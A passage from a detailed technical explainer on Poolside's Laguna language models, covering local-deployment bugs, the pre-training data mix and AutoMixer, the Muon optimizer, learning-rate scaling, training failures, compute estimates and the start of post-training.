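The standard version of llama.cpp couldn't load XS.2 in May 2026. The hackathon team behind the H200 measurements listed six changes it needed. The team also couldn't get llama.cpp to shrink the experts, so their "4-bit" file was still about 60 GB. linuxid10t's modified version could shrink them, which reduced the file to 20 GB. However, linuxid10t's notes describe gates only in the sliding-window layers, and Poolside's report describes them in every layer. If the modified software follows those notes, it runs a slightly different model. The software passed a few simple checks, including finding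 a code word in a 35,000-token text, but linuxid10t hadn't compared its numerical output with that of the reference software. By the time of the later S 2.1 model, standard llama.cpp had basic Laguna support, according to *Laguna S 2.1 GGUF*, and Poolside maintained its own version with DFlash.

Mac users had particular trouble at first. Poolside recommended mlx-lm, a program built on Apple's MLX software, but mlx-community's *Laguna XS 2.1 OptiQ 4bit* shows that the standard version of mlx-lm still lacked Laguna support when XS.2's successor, XS 2.1, came out. Poolside later published its own 4-bit build, *Laguna XS 2.1-NVFP4-mlx*. Separately, XS 2.1 could return empty chat replies when run in Ollama on a Mac. Poolside's INT4 card advised using a Linux machine with an Nvidia chip or sending prompts in raw form. Poolside and the Ollama team had not yet found the cause.

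A more serious fault affected Poolside's quantized versions in vLLM. With an FP8 cache, they could produce scrambled text on any Nvidia chip, including consumer cards, except those in the Hopper data-centre generation. In early May, the only workaround Poolside could suggest was turning off the FP8 cache, which doubles the cache's size. The cause was a bug in how vLLM counted attention heads, whose number varies between layers in XS.2. vLLM 0.22.0 fixed it.

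Users also reported smaller formatting faults. One wrote on Hugging Face that XS.2 ended every message with a stray closing tag. According to linuxid10t, local software has to remove the tag explicitly because it is an ordinary entry in the model's vocabulary rather than a special one. Another user pointed out that the conversation template turned reasoning off by default, although the model card describes it as on. Programs that rely on the template, such as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, would then run XS.2 without its reasoning step unless the user asked for it, which could make the model seem weaker than it is.

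### Memory needs of M.1

M.1 is too large for almost any personal computer. At 16 bits, its 225.8 billion parameters take up about 450 GB, and vLLM's *poolside/Laguna-M.1* recommends a server with eight H200 chips. The FP8 version runs on four H200s. The NVFP4 version takes up about 135 GB, more than the 128 GB in the MacBook Pro above, and requires Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. M.1 also has global attention in all 70 layers, so at 262,144 tokens an FP8 cache takes 37.6 GB, which is seven times as much as in XS.2 and more memory than a typical 4-bit XS.2 needs in total.

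## What were the models trained on?

Poolside pre-trained each model on at least 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens. Sampling the pool evenly would have used each token about 1.1 times, but Poolside sampled low-quality web pages lightly and repeated some of its best sources. It repeated those sources too often when training M.1.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* gives the final mix for XS.2. The token counts below assume a total of exactly 30 trillion.

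| Data group | Share | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 30.6% | 9.2 |
| Synthetic and code-text | 25.4% | 7.6 |
| Web | 25.2% | 7.6 |
| Maths | 9.0% | 2.7 |
| Knowledge | 6.6% | 2.0 |
| Instruction-like text | 1.4% | 0.4 |
| Academic papers | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Books | 0.7% | 0.2 |

The first two groups make up 56% of the mix. The web supplies a quarter, because it covers more topics and styles than anyone could collect by hand. The table leaves out the much smaller set of chats, reasoning examples and agent sessions that Poolside used after pre-training.

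### What went wrong with M.1's data

For M.1, Poolside filtered its data strictly and set the proportions of the mix by hand. Strict filtering raises the average quality of the text, which works well in a short training run, but a long run uses up the good text and has to repeat it. Suppose a filter leaves 200 billion tokens of excellent educational writing, and the mix gives them 5% of training. A run of 1 trillion tokens would need only 50 billion of them, but a run of 30 trillion would need 1.5 trillion, so it would go through the same text 7.5 times.

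*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose data proportions, cites earlier work that found almost no harm from up to four passes over the same text. Poolside repeated some of M.1's best data more times than was useful, which saturated the model too early, according to *The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026), a talk about building the Laguna models. Poolside also concluded that its hand-chosen proportions had divided the training budget badly between sources. It reports that smaller experiments confirmed both problems, but it hasn't published M.1's mix, so outsiders can't see how far off the proportions were.

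For XS.2, Poolside kept more web data, generated more synthetic text, and used an automated system called AutoMixer to choose the proportions of the training data, which it had previously set by hand.

### Ranking web pages instead of filtering them

The web data starts as raw HTML from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Poolside's parser extracts the text and removes menus and other boilerplate, and language-identification software selects the English pages. Poolside then removes near-duplicates, but only within each snapshot of the archive. Removing them across all snapshots would disproportionately remove good text, because pages that appear in several snapshots are more likely to contain relevant facts. The 27 trillion "unique" tokens therefore probably include near-copies of the same pages from different dates.

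Poolside rated sample documents from 0 to 5 on two scales, one for noise and one for information, to decide what counts as a useful page. A good programming tutorial surrounded by adverts would score high on both. A filter based only on noise would reject it, even though a model could learn from it. Poolside rated extra documents from the low end of the quality range, where worthless pages are hard to tell from useful but untidy ones.

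An openly available model called Propella then tags each page in the full collection for several properties, including educational value, information density and commercial bias. Poolside combines these tags into one score, which it uses to discard 25.8% of the web samples and sort the rest into quality buckets. It set the boundaries between buckets by comparing pairs of documents blind and checking that those on either side differed noticeably in value. The lower a bucket's quality, the less Poolside samples from it for training, so a page that passes the filter may still never be used.

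Under the new method, about 34% of the high-quality documents that Poolside's old rules and word-based classifiers had excluded become eligible for training. Poolside doesn't say how many documents this is or why the other two-thirds are still excluded. It probably used its own quality scores to decide which documents were high-quality, which would make the figure partly circular.

Poolside reports in its longer release post that the method yields about twice as many unique tokens as a strict pipeline without hurting performance, and that the advantage persists in longer training runs. It also found that the top-quality pages lean towards science and reasoning, so keeping only those would have reduced the range of subjects as well as the amount of text.

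### Text written by other models

Synthetic data is text that a language model has written, usually starting from a real document. Poolside generated about 4.4 trillion tokens of it in four main ways.

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model rewrite existing text. It might turn a long article about hash tables into questions and answers, or add explanations to raw code. Because the original supplies the content, even a small model can do this reliably. Poolside made on the order of a trillion tokens this way.

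A second method converts material from one form to another. Abdin, who leads Poolside's synthetic data work, gave the example of turning maths problems into code. Other pipelines translate code between programming languages. This method produced on the order of 10 billion tokens.

Poolside generated harder material, including textbooks, in several stages, because a model's output becomes less correct and less varied when a task is too hard to do in one go. Abdin compared this to writing a novel, where a model that first settles the setting, characters and plot will write better chapters than one that starts straight away. Checks between stages removed weak drafts before later stages built on them. This method accounts for on the order of 100 billion tokens.

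The last method is simulated dialogue. Two model-driven agents might discuss the error report from a crashed program, while a separate orchestrator controls how the conversation continues and when it ends. This method added on the order of 10 billion tokens.

These are rough orders of magnitude, but rewriting must account for most of the 4.4 trillion. Most of Poolside's synthetic data therefore rewords text the model already had. This directly addresses M.1's repetition problem. Abdin showed results in which replacing some of the repeated tokens with rewritten versions worked better than repeating the originals, though she advised against reading much into the exact numbers. A rewritten page contains mostly the same facts as the original, so a count of unique tokens overstates how much new information the model gets.

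### Is the synthetic share 13% or 25%?

Poolside says synthetic data makes up about 13% of XS.2's pre-training mix, but the "synthetic and code-text" group in the table above accounts for 25.4%. Poolside doesn't explain the difference, though the size of the synthetic pool suggests that the group also includes non-synthetic data. At 13%, XS.2's 30 trillion training tokens would include 3.9 trillion synthetic tokens, which fits within the pool of 4.4 trillion. If the whole 25.4% were synthetic, training would have used 7.6 trillion synthetic tokens, or about 1.7 passes through the pool. That seems unlikely, because the synthetic data was made to reduce repetition.

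The group most likely combines synthetic text with human-written text about code, such as documentation. If so, synthetic data makes up at most about half of the group, and people wrote the other 12.4 percentage points or more. The synthetic part may be even smaller, because Poolside also rewrote web pages and scientific documents and may count some of the rewritten text under other headings.

### How AutoMixer chooses the proportions

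Poolside had more than 50 groups of datasets to combine and couldn't train a full model on every promising mixture. AutoMixer trains many small models, called proxies, on different mixtures and uses their scores to predict how other mixtures would perform.

It starts from a prior, a mixture $x_0$ that Poolside designed by hand, and samples variations on it:

$$x \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha x_0), \qquad \|x - x_0\|_1 < \varepsilon$$

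Here $x$ is a list with one share per dataset group. The Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to 1, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps them closer to the prior. The second condition adds up the differences between the new and old shares and rejects any mixture where the total reaches $\varepsilon$.

Each AutoMixer run trains about 60 proxy models. Each proxy is a mixture-of-experts model with about 0.5 billion parameters and is trained on about 60 billion tokens, so a run uses about 3.6 trillion tokens. Even if the proxies used all their parameters for every token, a run would take only about 2% of the computation needed to pre-train XS.2.

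Poolside then tests the proxies in five areas: coding, mathematical reasoning, science knowledge, common sense and general knowledge. For each area $j$, it fits a regressor $f_j$, a formula that predicts the score from the mixture. Finally, AutoMixer looks for the mixture that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_j w_j f_j(x) + \lambda \sum_i x_i \ln\frac{x_i}{x_{0,i}}$$

The weights $w_j$ set how much each skill matters. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the mixture equals the prior and grows as the mixture moves away from it. The setting $\lambda$ determines how heavily AutoMixer penalises this difference.

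Suppose there are two sources, code and web text, with a prior of 50% each. Three proxies trained on 40%, 50% and 60% code score 32, 35 and 38 in coding, and 56, 55 and 54 in common sense. Straight lines fit these results exactly. With a code share of $c$, the coding score is $20 + 30c$ and the common-sense score is $60 - 10c$. The table shows what AutoMixer would compute with equal weights and $\lambda = 10$.

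| Code share | Coding | Common sense | Average | KL penalty | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 60% | 38.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 45.8 |
| 73% | 41.9 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 1.1 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.9 | 43.1 |

Without the penalty, the best choice would be 100% code, although no proxy trained on a mixture like that. With the penalty, the best choice is 73% code, which is still above the range the proxies covered. AutoMixer therefore applies the distance limit again when it picks the final mixture. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, the limit would keep code below 60%, where the predictions are based on actual results.

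The real regressors are non-linear, but they showed similar trade-offs. Synthetic and curated code strongly improved coding, while general web text tended to hurt it. Varied maths from the web helped with maths, and conversational and knowledge-focused text improved common sense. XS.2's final mix has more maths and more synthetic and code-related text than M.1's, but also a wider range of web data.

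### Did the new mix work?

Poolside tested the optimised mixture against the hand-made prior on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The table shows changes relative to the score with the prior.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Used to choose the mix** | | |
| HumanEval+ | Short Python functions | +43% |
| MBPP+ | Basic Python problems | +15% |
| CRUXEval, input | Working out a program's input | +54% |
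| CRUXEval, output | Working out a program's output | +48% |
| MultiPL-E | Coding in many languages | +27% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | +41% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | +5% |
| **Held out** | | |
| MATH | Competition maths | +25% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | +39% |
| APTBench-4k | Early signs of agent skills | +35% |
| BigCodeBench | Coding with software libraries | +16% |
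| **Common sense** | | |
| ARC-C | School science questions | −6.8% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | −1.4% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | −0.9% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the next sentence | −1.3% |

AutoMixer didn't use the held-out tests to choose the mixture, so the gains on them show that it did more than tune the data to a few benchmarks. But all four tests measure coding, maths or agent skills, which are close to what AutoMixer was optimising. Outside those areas the mix lowered scores slightly, which Poolside attributes to the objectives it chose. The drop on ARC-C is probably real, while the other three are small enough to be noise.

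The gains are also hard to judge because Poolside reports relative changes without the underlying scores or the variation between runs. A 39% rise could take a score from 10 to 13.9 or from 40 to 55.6. Still, gains this large on so many coding tests are unlikely to be luck. Their size depends on how good the prior was, and Poolside describes it as a strong baseline from a series of more expensive experiments.

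The bigger uncertainty is scale, because XS.2 trained on about 20 times as many tokens as this test model, and repetition, the problem Poolside most wanted to fix, grows with the length of training. Poolside says AutoMixer simulates the repetition rate of the full run, but doesn't explain how. AutoMixer could shrink each dataset so that a proxy repeats it as often as XS.2 would. Poolside also hasn't published a comparison of the old and new mixtures at full length, which would be very expensive.

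### How AutoMixer compares with earlier methods

The basic method comes from *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of 17 sources and fitted a regressor to the results. The regressor's predicted ranking of 64 new mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking of 1-billion-parameter models trained on them. This supports the assumption behind all these methods, that a mixture which beats another in small models will also beat it in large ones.

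| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | AutoMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proxies | 512 | at least 3 per source, plus 3 | about 60 |
| Parameters per proxy | 1 million | 30 million | about 500 million |
| Tokens per proxy | 1 billion | 3 billion | about 60 billion |
| Sources | 17 | 24 in the main tests | more than 50 |
| Repetition | no limit | capped | simulated |

AutoMixer uses far fewer proxies than the earlier work recommends. Chen and colleagues propose a rule for their own type of regressor that requires at least 153 proxies for 50 sources, where a unique solution needs at least 51. Liu and colleagues also found that adding proxies helped more than training them longer. Their predictions were better with 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each than with 128 trained on 0.8 billion each.

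Poolside probably needed larger proxies because it wanted to measure coding ability. A model with a million parameters can't write a working program, so it would score close to zero with any mixture. The earlier studies avoided this problem by measuring how well their proxies predicted given text. Poolside's narrow search around the prior partly makes up for having fewer proxies, because the regressors have a smaller range of mixtures to learn. But with about 60 results and more than 50 inputs, AutoMixer's estimates for individual datasets are likely to be much less reliable than its overall recommendation, which Poolside tested.

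The results from Chen and colleagues support the KL penalty. The mixture with the best predicted score did worse in practice than one chosen with a moderate penalty, because the optimiser also exploits errors in the predictions. Their results are less favourable to grouping skills into broad areas, as AutoMixer does. Separate regressors for each of 52 tasks led to better mixtures than a single regressor for the average, but regressors for three broad groups did not. Grouping still lets Poolside give coding more weight than other skills.

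Liu and colleagues also found that general web text was most strongly linked to better benchmark scores, whereas AutoMixer found that it tended to hurt coding. These findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues mostly tested reading, common sense and basic knowledge, and did not test coding. AutoMixer's losses on common sense fit this explanation.

In *Poolside's Model Factory*, Brandizzi questions whether one fixed mixture is enough. A model needs different data after 2 trillion tokens than after 200 billion, so Brandizzi would recompute the mixture during training. Poolside may already have varied it somewhat, since its description of the learning-rate experiments mentions a "stage-1 mix". This suggests that at least one later stage had different proportions, but Poolside has published only the combined figures.

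### What Poolside hasn't disclosed

Apart from Common Crawl, Poolside doesn't name the datasets it used for pre-training. It doesn't identify the code repositories, books or papers, or state their licences. It also leaves out most of AutoMixer's settings, including the prior, the skill weights and the strength of the penalty, so another team could copy the method but couldn't reproduce the exact mixture. The training datasets for the successor, XS 2.1, are also undisclosed, according to NVIDIA's model page.

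Brandizzi attributes Poolside's silence about its training sources to European copyright law, which has no equivalent of the American fair-use defence, so a company with a base in Europe risks lawsuits by naming them. That is a reasonable guess, but Poolside hasn't given this reason.

Poolside also doesn't name the teacher models that wrote the synthetic pre-training text. Poolside trained XS.2 from scratch, but the training data included trillions of tokens written by other models, so XS.2 could have picked up their mistakes and habits. Without the teachers' names, outsiders can't tell which models those mistakes would come from, or whether the teachers' licences restrict how others may use their output.

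## How was pre-training run, and was Laguna XS.2 built in five weeks?

Kant and Warner say XS.2 went from the start of pre-training to public release in five weeks, so pre-training would have begun around 24 March 2026. This is believable, because pre-training probably took only eight or nine days. But the five weeks don't include the work on the data, the design experiments or the training software. Poolside had developed much of this for M.1, whose training went less smoothly.

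### The Muon optimizer

In each step of pre-training, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the training software then computes the gradient, which shows how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. XS.2 trained on 24 million tokens per step, so 30 trillion tokens took about 1.25 million steps.

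Many developers use an optimizer called AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, based on that parameter's own recent gradients. Poolside used Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once, and kept AdamW for parameters that don't form matrices. For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$ at step $t$, Muon computes

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$$

$$G_t + \mu M_t = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad O_t = U V^\top$$

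$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,(c\,O_t + \lambda W_t)$$

The first line computes the momentum $M_t$, a running total of gradients in which older ones fade because $\mu$ is slightly below 1. Random differences between batches largely cancel out in this total. Muon then adds the newest gradient again to give it a little more weight.

The second line is orthogonalisation. Every matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength listed in $\Sigma$. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest and would otherwise dominate the update. Muon keeps the directions but sets every strength to about 1, so the model also learns from the weaker directions.

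The third line updates the weights. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the change, and $c$ is a scale factor that depends on the size of the matrix. The term $\lambda W_t$ is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large.

Finding the directions exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication. The simplest version divides the matrix by its overall size to get $X$, then repeatedly replaces $X$ with $1.5X - 0.5XX^\top X$. Each replacement leaves the directions unchanged and turns each strength $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$.

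For example, a matrix with strengths of 3 and 1 has an overall size of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, and dividing the strengths by this gives 0.95 and 0.32. The larger strength is almost 1 after one round. The smaller one rises to 0.46, 0.64, 0.83 and 0.96, then reaches 1.00 in the fifth round. Poolside uses different coefficients in each round, following a published method that converges faster.

Poolside reports in its longer release post that, in early tests, Muon reached the same training loss (prediction error) as AdamW in about 15% fewer steps. If that held for the full run, AdamW would have needed about 220,000 more steps to train XS.2 equally well. Poolside hasn't published the loss curves or said how carefully it tuned AdamW, and a poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the gain. Muon also uses less memory because it stores one running value per parameter, while AdamW stores two. At 32 bits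 per value, this saves about 900 GB for each full copy of M.1.

The drawback is the extra computation. Poolside splits each matrix across several GPUs, but Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix. Poolside therefore assigns each matrix to one GPU, which collects the pieces of the gradient, orthogonalises the result and sends the pieces back. This avoids having every GPU in the group collect every matrix and repeat the same calculation. With 8 GPUs and 80 equally large matrices, each GPU would process 10 matrices instead of 80.

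This requires more communication, but the GPUs can send data for some matrices while they compute others. During M.1's pre-training, the optimizer took less than 1% of each step's time. Needing fewer steps therefore saves far more time than the optimizer adds, even if the true reduction in steps is well below 15%.

### Choosing the learning rate

Training can become unstable if the learning rate is too high and wastes computation if it is too low. Trying several rates on the full model would have taken too much compute, so Poolside tested them on small models and extrapolated.

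It trained four mixture-of-experts models, with 0.3 to 2.2 billion active parameters, at six learning rates and on 30 to 480 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, Poolside fitted a parabola to the losses at different learning rates and took its lowest point as the best rate. A formula fitted to these points, which Poolside gives in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, predicts the best rate for other sizes:

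$$\text{lr}^{\star}(N, D) = 10^{4.488} \cdot N^{-0.4639} \cdot D^{-0.2661}$$

$N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the active parameters lowers the best rate by about 28%, and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 17%.

For XS.2, $N$ is 3.0 billion and $D$ is 30 trillion. The exponents of ten add up to 4.488 − 4.396 − 3.586 = −3.494, which gives a learning rate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The small models trained on about 8 million tokens per step, but XS.2 trained on 24 million. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a higher learning rate, so Poolside multiplied the rate by the square root of the batch-size ratio, √3 = 1.73, to get about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. It then used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to leave a small safety margin.

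The model size is only slightly outside the tested range, but 30 trillion tokens is more than 60 times the largest amount tested. A small error in the token exponent would therefore matter. If the true exponent were −0.20 instead of −0.27, the best rate for XS.2 would be about 30% higher than predicted.

Poolside also applied the formula to Kimi K2, a much larger model from another company. The formula predicted a learning rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas Kimi K2's developers used 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is weak evidence for or against the formula, since outsiders don't know whether 2 × 10⁻⁴ was the best choice, and Poolside calls the comparison only suggestive. XS.2 trained smoothly, so 5 × 10⁻⁴ wasn't far too high, but a different rate might have produced a better model.

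The formula gives the peak learning rate, but the rate changes during training. For XS.2, it rose to the peak in a short warmup, stayed there for most of the run, and fell to 5% of the peak over the last 30% of steps, or roughly 9 trillion tokens. M.1 used a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls gradually through almost the whole run. XS.2's newer schedule lets Poolside compare data mixes with less compute, because it can start from one saved copy of the model from the constant phase and run only a short final phase for each mix.

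### Extending the context window

Poolside pre-trained XS.2 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, because attention takes more compute per token on longer sequences. It then trained the model on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 and another 100 billion in sequences of 128,000. These two stages added less than 1% to the total number of training tokens.

The model needs this training because, in a longer text, the slowly rotating pairs of numbers in its rotary position encoding reach angles that didn't occur in earlier training. Poolside used a published method called YaRN, which slows these pairs down so that long distances produce angles from the range already trained on. It leaves the fast pairs, which encode the order of nearby tokens, mostly unchanged. Only the global attention layers need the adjustment, because the sliding-window layers cover at most 512 tokens.

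The learning rate continued from its low value at the end of pre-training and fell further, to 1% of the original peak. In Poolside's experiments, this worked better than raising the rate again. Poolside then averaged the ten most recent saved copies of the model, weighting later ones more heavily, to reduce random variation in the final base model.

The last extension, from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, involved no training. Poolside doubled YaRN's scale setting, so a distance of 256,000 tokens gives the slow pairs about the same angles that 128,000 did before. This makes positions harder to tell apart, because the angles between them are smaller. Poolside ran its coding benchmarks with the 256,000-token window, but most coding tasks don't fill it. The technical report includes no test of how well the finished model finds or uses information near the far end of the window.

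### What went wrong before XS.2

Poolside hit the first serious problem in preliminary experiments with Muon. After about 450 billion tokens, the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer collapsed, which is an extreme form of the imbalance that load balancing is meant to prevent. The collapse spread through the first three such layers until training failed completely.

The cause was a mismatch in weight decay. Orthogonalised matrices have small entries. In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a typical entry is 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. AdamW's changes are typically about ten times as large before the learning rate is applied, so plain Muon needs a learning rate about ten times as high. But the learning rate also multiplies weight decay, so the matrices shrank about ten times as fast as the other parameters. Poolside adopted the scale factor $c$ from Moonlight, an earlier model trained with Muon. This factor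 makes Muon's changes about as large as AdamW's, so both optimizers can use the same learning rate.

M.1's output layer caused a different problem. This layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so nothing in Poolside's training stopped the scores from drifting. In M.1 they drifted strongly upwards. Several GPUs shared the output layer, and each computed part of the gradient that goes back to the rest of the model. They added these parts in BF16, a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant digits.

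Adding numbers in BF16 is risky when large values should cancel out. For example, 256 + 0.9 − 256 equals 0.9, but BF16 rounds 256.9 to 256, so the result is 0. Something similar probably happened in M.1. When all scores drift upwards together, each GPU's part of the gradient can contain a large shared component that should cancel out in the total. Rounding instead leaves an error that spreads through the model. Poolside fixed this by adding the parts in 32-bit precision. It could have penalised the drift, as some other developers do, but the more precise sum was enough to stabilise training.

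Padding tokens, which made up about 5% of M.1's training tokens, caused a subtler fault. Since they carried no information and didn't mix with the surrounding text, they all reached the router with identical vectors, and the router sent them all to the same experts. With perfect balance, each expert would process about 6% of tokens, but one that also received all the padding would have to process about 11%. For XS.2, Poolside added an option to keep padding out of the router, and tests confirmed that this made routing more stable.

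Faulty hardware was harder to spot. In one run, for a model Poolside doesn't identify, a single machine was making arithmetic errors. GPUs have error correction for their memory but not for their arithmetic circuits, so the machine kept working and returned wrong numbers. The overall size of the gradient jumped to about a million. The machine had been used in earlier runs, where smaller activations made the symptoms easy to miss. Poolside removed it, and training recovered after a short correction period.

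Poolside guards against such faults by comparing copies of the model. During training, several copies process different text, combine their gradients and make identical updates, so their weights should match exactly. The software regularly computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, for each copy. If the hashes differ, something has gone wrong. These checks also uncovered software bugs. In one case, a conversion error when saving and loading the optimizer's state left one copy with settings in 64-bit precision while the others used 32-bit, and their weights slowly diverged.

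M.1 had another problem after pre-training, when Poolside introduced special tokens that mark, for example, where the model's reasoning or a tool request begins and ends. The tokens' vectors were still random, which caused sudden jumps in the gradient and left some experts inactive. Poolside replaced each random vector with the average of the vectors for the pieces of text that make up the token's name, then trained only the input and output layers for 100 steps before continuing. Random vectors had worked for XS.2.

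Poolside reports no further stability problems in XS.2's pre-training. That helps explain the short schedule, since an unexplained failure can add days of investigation and repeated training.

### How long did pre-training take?

Poolside hasn't published the length of either run, but it can be estimated. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. For XS.2, this gives 6 × 3.0 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.4 × 10²³ operations. M.1 needed about 4.2 × 10²⁴, nearly eight times as many.

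Poolside trained both models on Nvidia H200 GPUs, which can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs achieve only part of this, so the estimates below assume 40%, with 20% as a pessimistic alternative.

| | Laguna XS.2 | Laguna M.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,048 | 6,144 |
| Estimated operations | 5.4 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Estimated days at 40% of peak | 8 | 20 |
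| Estimated days at 20% of peak | 15 | 40 |

The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which could add about a sixth to the computation for XS.2 and bring its estimated training time at 40% utilization to nine days. Reaching 40% can also be hard with mixture-of-experts models because the GPUs have to exchange tokens. Poolside spreads the experts over groups of eight GPUs, so a token often has to travel to another GPU and back in every layer. To save time, 8 of the 132 processing units on each GPU copy incoming tokens while the others start work on those that have already arrived.

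Even with the GPUs running at 20% of their peak, XS.2 would have finished pre-training with almost three of the five weeks to spare. Pre-training alone would have filled the five weeks only if the GPUs had run at about 9% of peak. The time left after pre-training had to cover context extension, post-training, quantization and testing. That schedule is tight, especially since reinforcement learning ran for many days, but feasible.

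The run was also short in large part because the model is small. On the same 2,048 GPUs, M.1 would have taken about 60 days at 40% of peak. A company with enough GPUs, finished data and a tested recipe could pre-train a model like XS.2 quickly without any unusual software.

### What do the five weeks leave out?

Poolside's technical report describes the five weeks in two different ways. In one place, they run from the start of training to release, which matches the launch announcement. In another, they cover XS.2 "from inception to delivery", which would include designing the model.

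The dates don't support the second version. Poolside also writes in the report that it started XS.2 just after M.1's pre-training finished. According to its longer release post, M.1 finished at the end of 2025, about 12 weeks before XS.2's pre-training began. Both statements can be true if Poolside began designing XS.2 in January and training it in late March. In that case, XS.2 took about four months from inception to delivery.

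Poolside must have done much of the work before late March, because the results determined how it trained the model. The six runs of the largest test model for the learning-rate formula would have taken about 7% as much computation as XS.2's pre-training. The attention experiments, with six designs and five reruns, add about 9%. One run of AutoMixer, which chose the data mix, adds at most 2%. Together, these published experiments come to nearly a fifth of the main run's computation, and Poolside surely ran others.

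Preparing the web pages and the synthetic text also took time. Poolside reused M.1's post-training recipe for XS.2 with minor changes, and post-trained the two models in parallel. It had therefore already solved many problems that a new team would have to solve during those five weeks.

The software is much older. Rowell and Kant, in *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, trace it to 2023, when Poolside had a few machines and wrote its own training program, called Monster. Monster was fast in places but hard to change, and Poolside later replaced it with Titan. Titan builds on an open-source project from the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and Poolside has since made more than 2,200 changes to the open-source code.

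### How the Model Factory saved time

The Model Factory is Poolside's collection of software for preparing data and for training, testing and running models. It probably helped the schedule most by letting XS.2 reuse almost everything from M.1. Poolside defines every experiment and training run in code, in one shared repository. When a design change worked in a small test, Poolside could add it to XS.2 by changing M.1's configuration, without rewriting research code for a large run.

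The Factory also reduces waiting by streaming data to the training machines during training, so a run can begin while other software is still preparing later parts of the dataset. Many developers instead prepare a complete dataset and copy it over before they start. With streaming, changing the data mix only requires new settings. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kant called streaming one of the first things that made the system work.

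Poolside replaced its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to GPUs, for the same reason. The old one could take tens of minutes to place a job when the cluster was busy, while the new one consistently takes less than a minute. The speed matters because of how many experiments Poolside runs, which Kant put at 10,000 to 20,000 a month for a team of fewer than 70 researchers. He said AI agents now write much of the code and launch many of the jobs.

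Long runs also need less supervision. The software stress-tests each machine before training, and if a run stalls, it replaces faulty machines and restarts from the latest saved copy. It alerts an engineer only if this fails. Rowell and Kant recall that Malibu v1, Poolside's first model, needed weeks of almost constant attention. Kant told Latent Space that he couldn't remember a serious out-of-hours emergency in 2026. The exceptions he gave were mistakes in the first few hours of a run, which engineers fix while still at work.

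Some of Poolside's marketing goes further. *The Model Factory*, a page on Poolside's website, says that experiments that used to take weeks to schedule now run in under an hour. AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West's most capable open-weight model*, which carries Poolside's own description, says the experiments themselves "once took weeks". The claim about scheduling is plausible, but not every experiment can finish in under an hour. By the estimates above, one of the attention experiments would need about 3,200 GPU-hours, so finishing it in an hour would take more than 3,000 GPUs.

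Nobody outside Poolside has checked how much time the Factory saves, but the next model suggests that XS.2's speed wasn't a one-off. Laguna S 2.1 has 118 billion parameters, 8 billion active. Poolside began pre-training it on 22 May 2026 with 4,096 H200 GPUs, according to The Decoder, and launched it just under nine weeks after training started, according to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1*. Poolside's earlier models had taken about six months each. The company also advertises a "roughly five-week cadence", but if each model takes nine weeks, it could only maintain that by working on several at once.

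## How were the models taught to work as coding agents?

Poolside turned its base models into coding agents in three stages. In mid-training, each model trained on about 60 billion tokens of chats, written-out reasoning and agent sessions. In supervised fine-tuning, it made up to three passes over about 40 billion tokens, mostly records of agents working on code. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks and learned from the results. The first two stages used at most 180 billion tokens, 0.6% of the number used in pre-training.

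### Mid-training

Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text is now formatted as a conversation, with markers for reasoning and tool requests. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, about 40% of the training was on logic and reasoning, 30% on coding and agent sessions, and 30% on general chat. The peak learning rate was one-fiftieth of that in XS.2's pre-training, so each step changed the model only slightly.

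With early versions of this mix, the model skipped its reasoning or produced nonsense instead on some tests when the task came without tools. The likely cause is a correlation in the data. If most examples with reasoning also include tools, the model can learn to reason only when it has tools. Poolside fixed the problem by balancing features such as the number and variety of tools, the length of the reasoning and the number of turns in a conversation across subjects.

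For XS.2, someone outside the core post-training team ran both imitation stages using the tools and settings from M.1. This fits Poolside's account of how it finished the model quickly.

### Supervised fine-tuning

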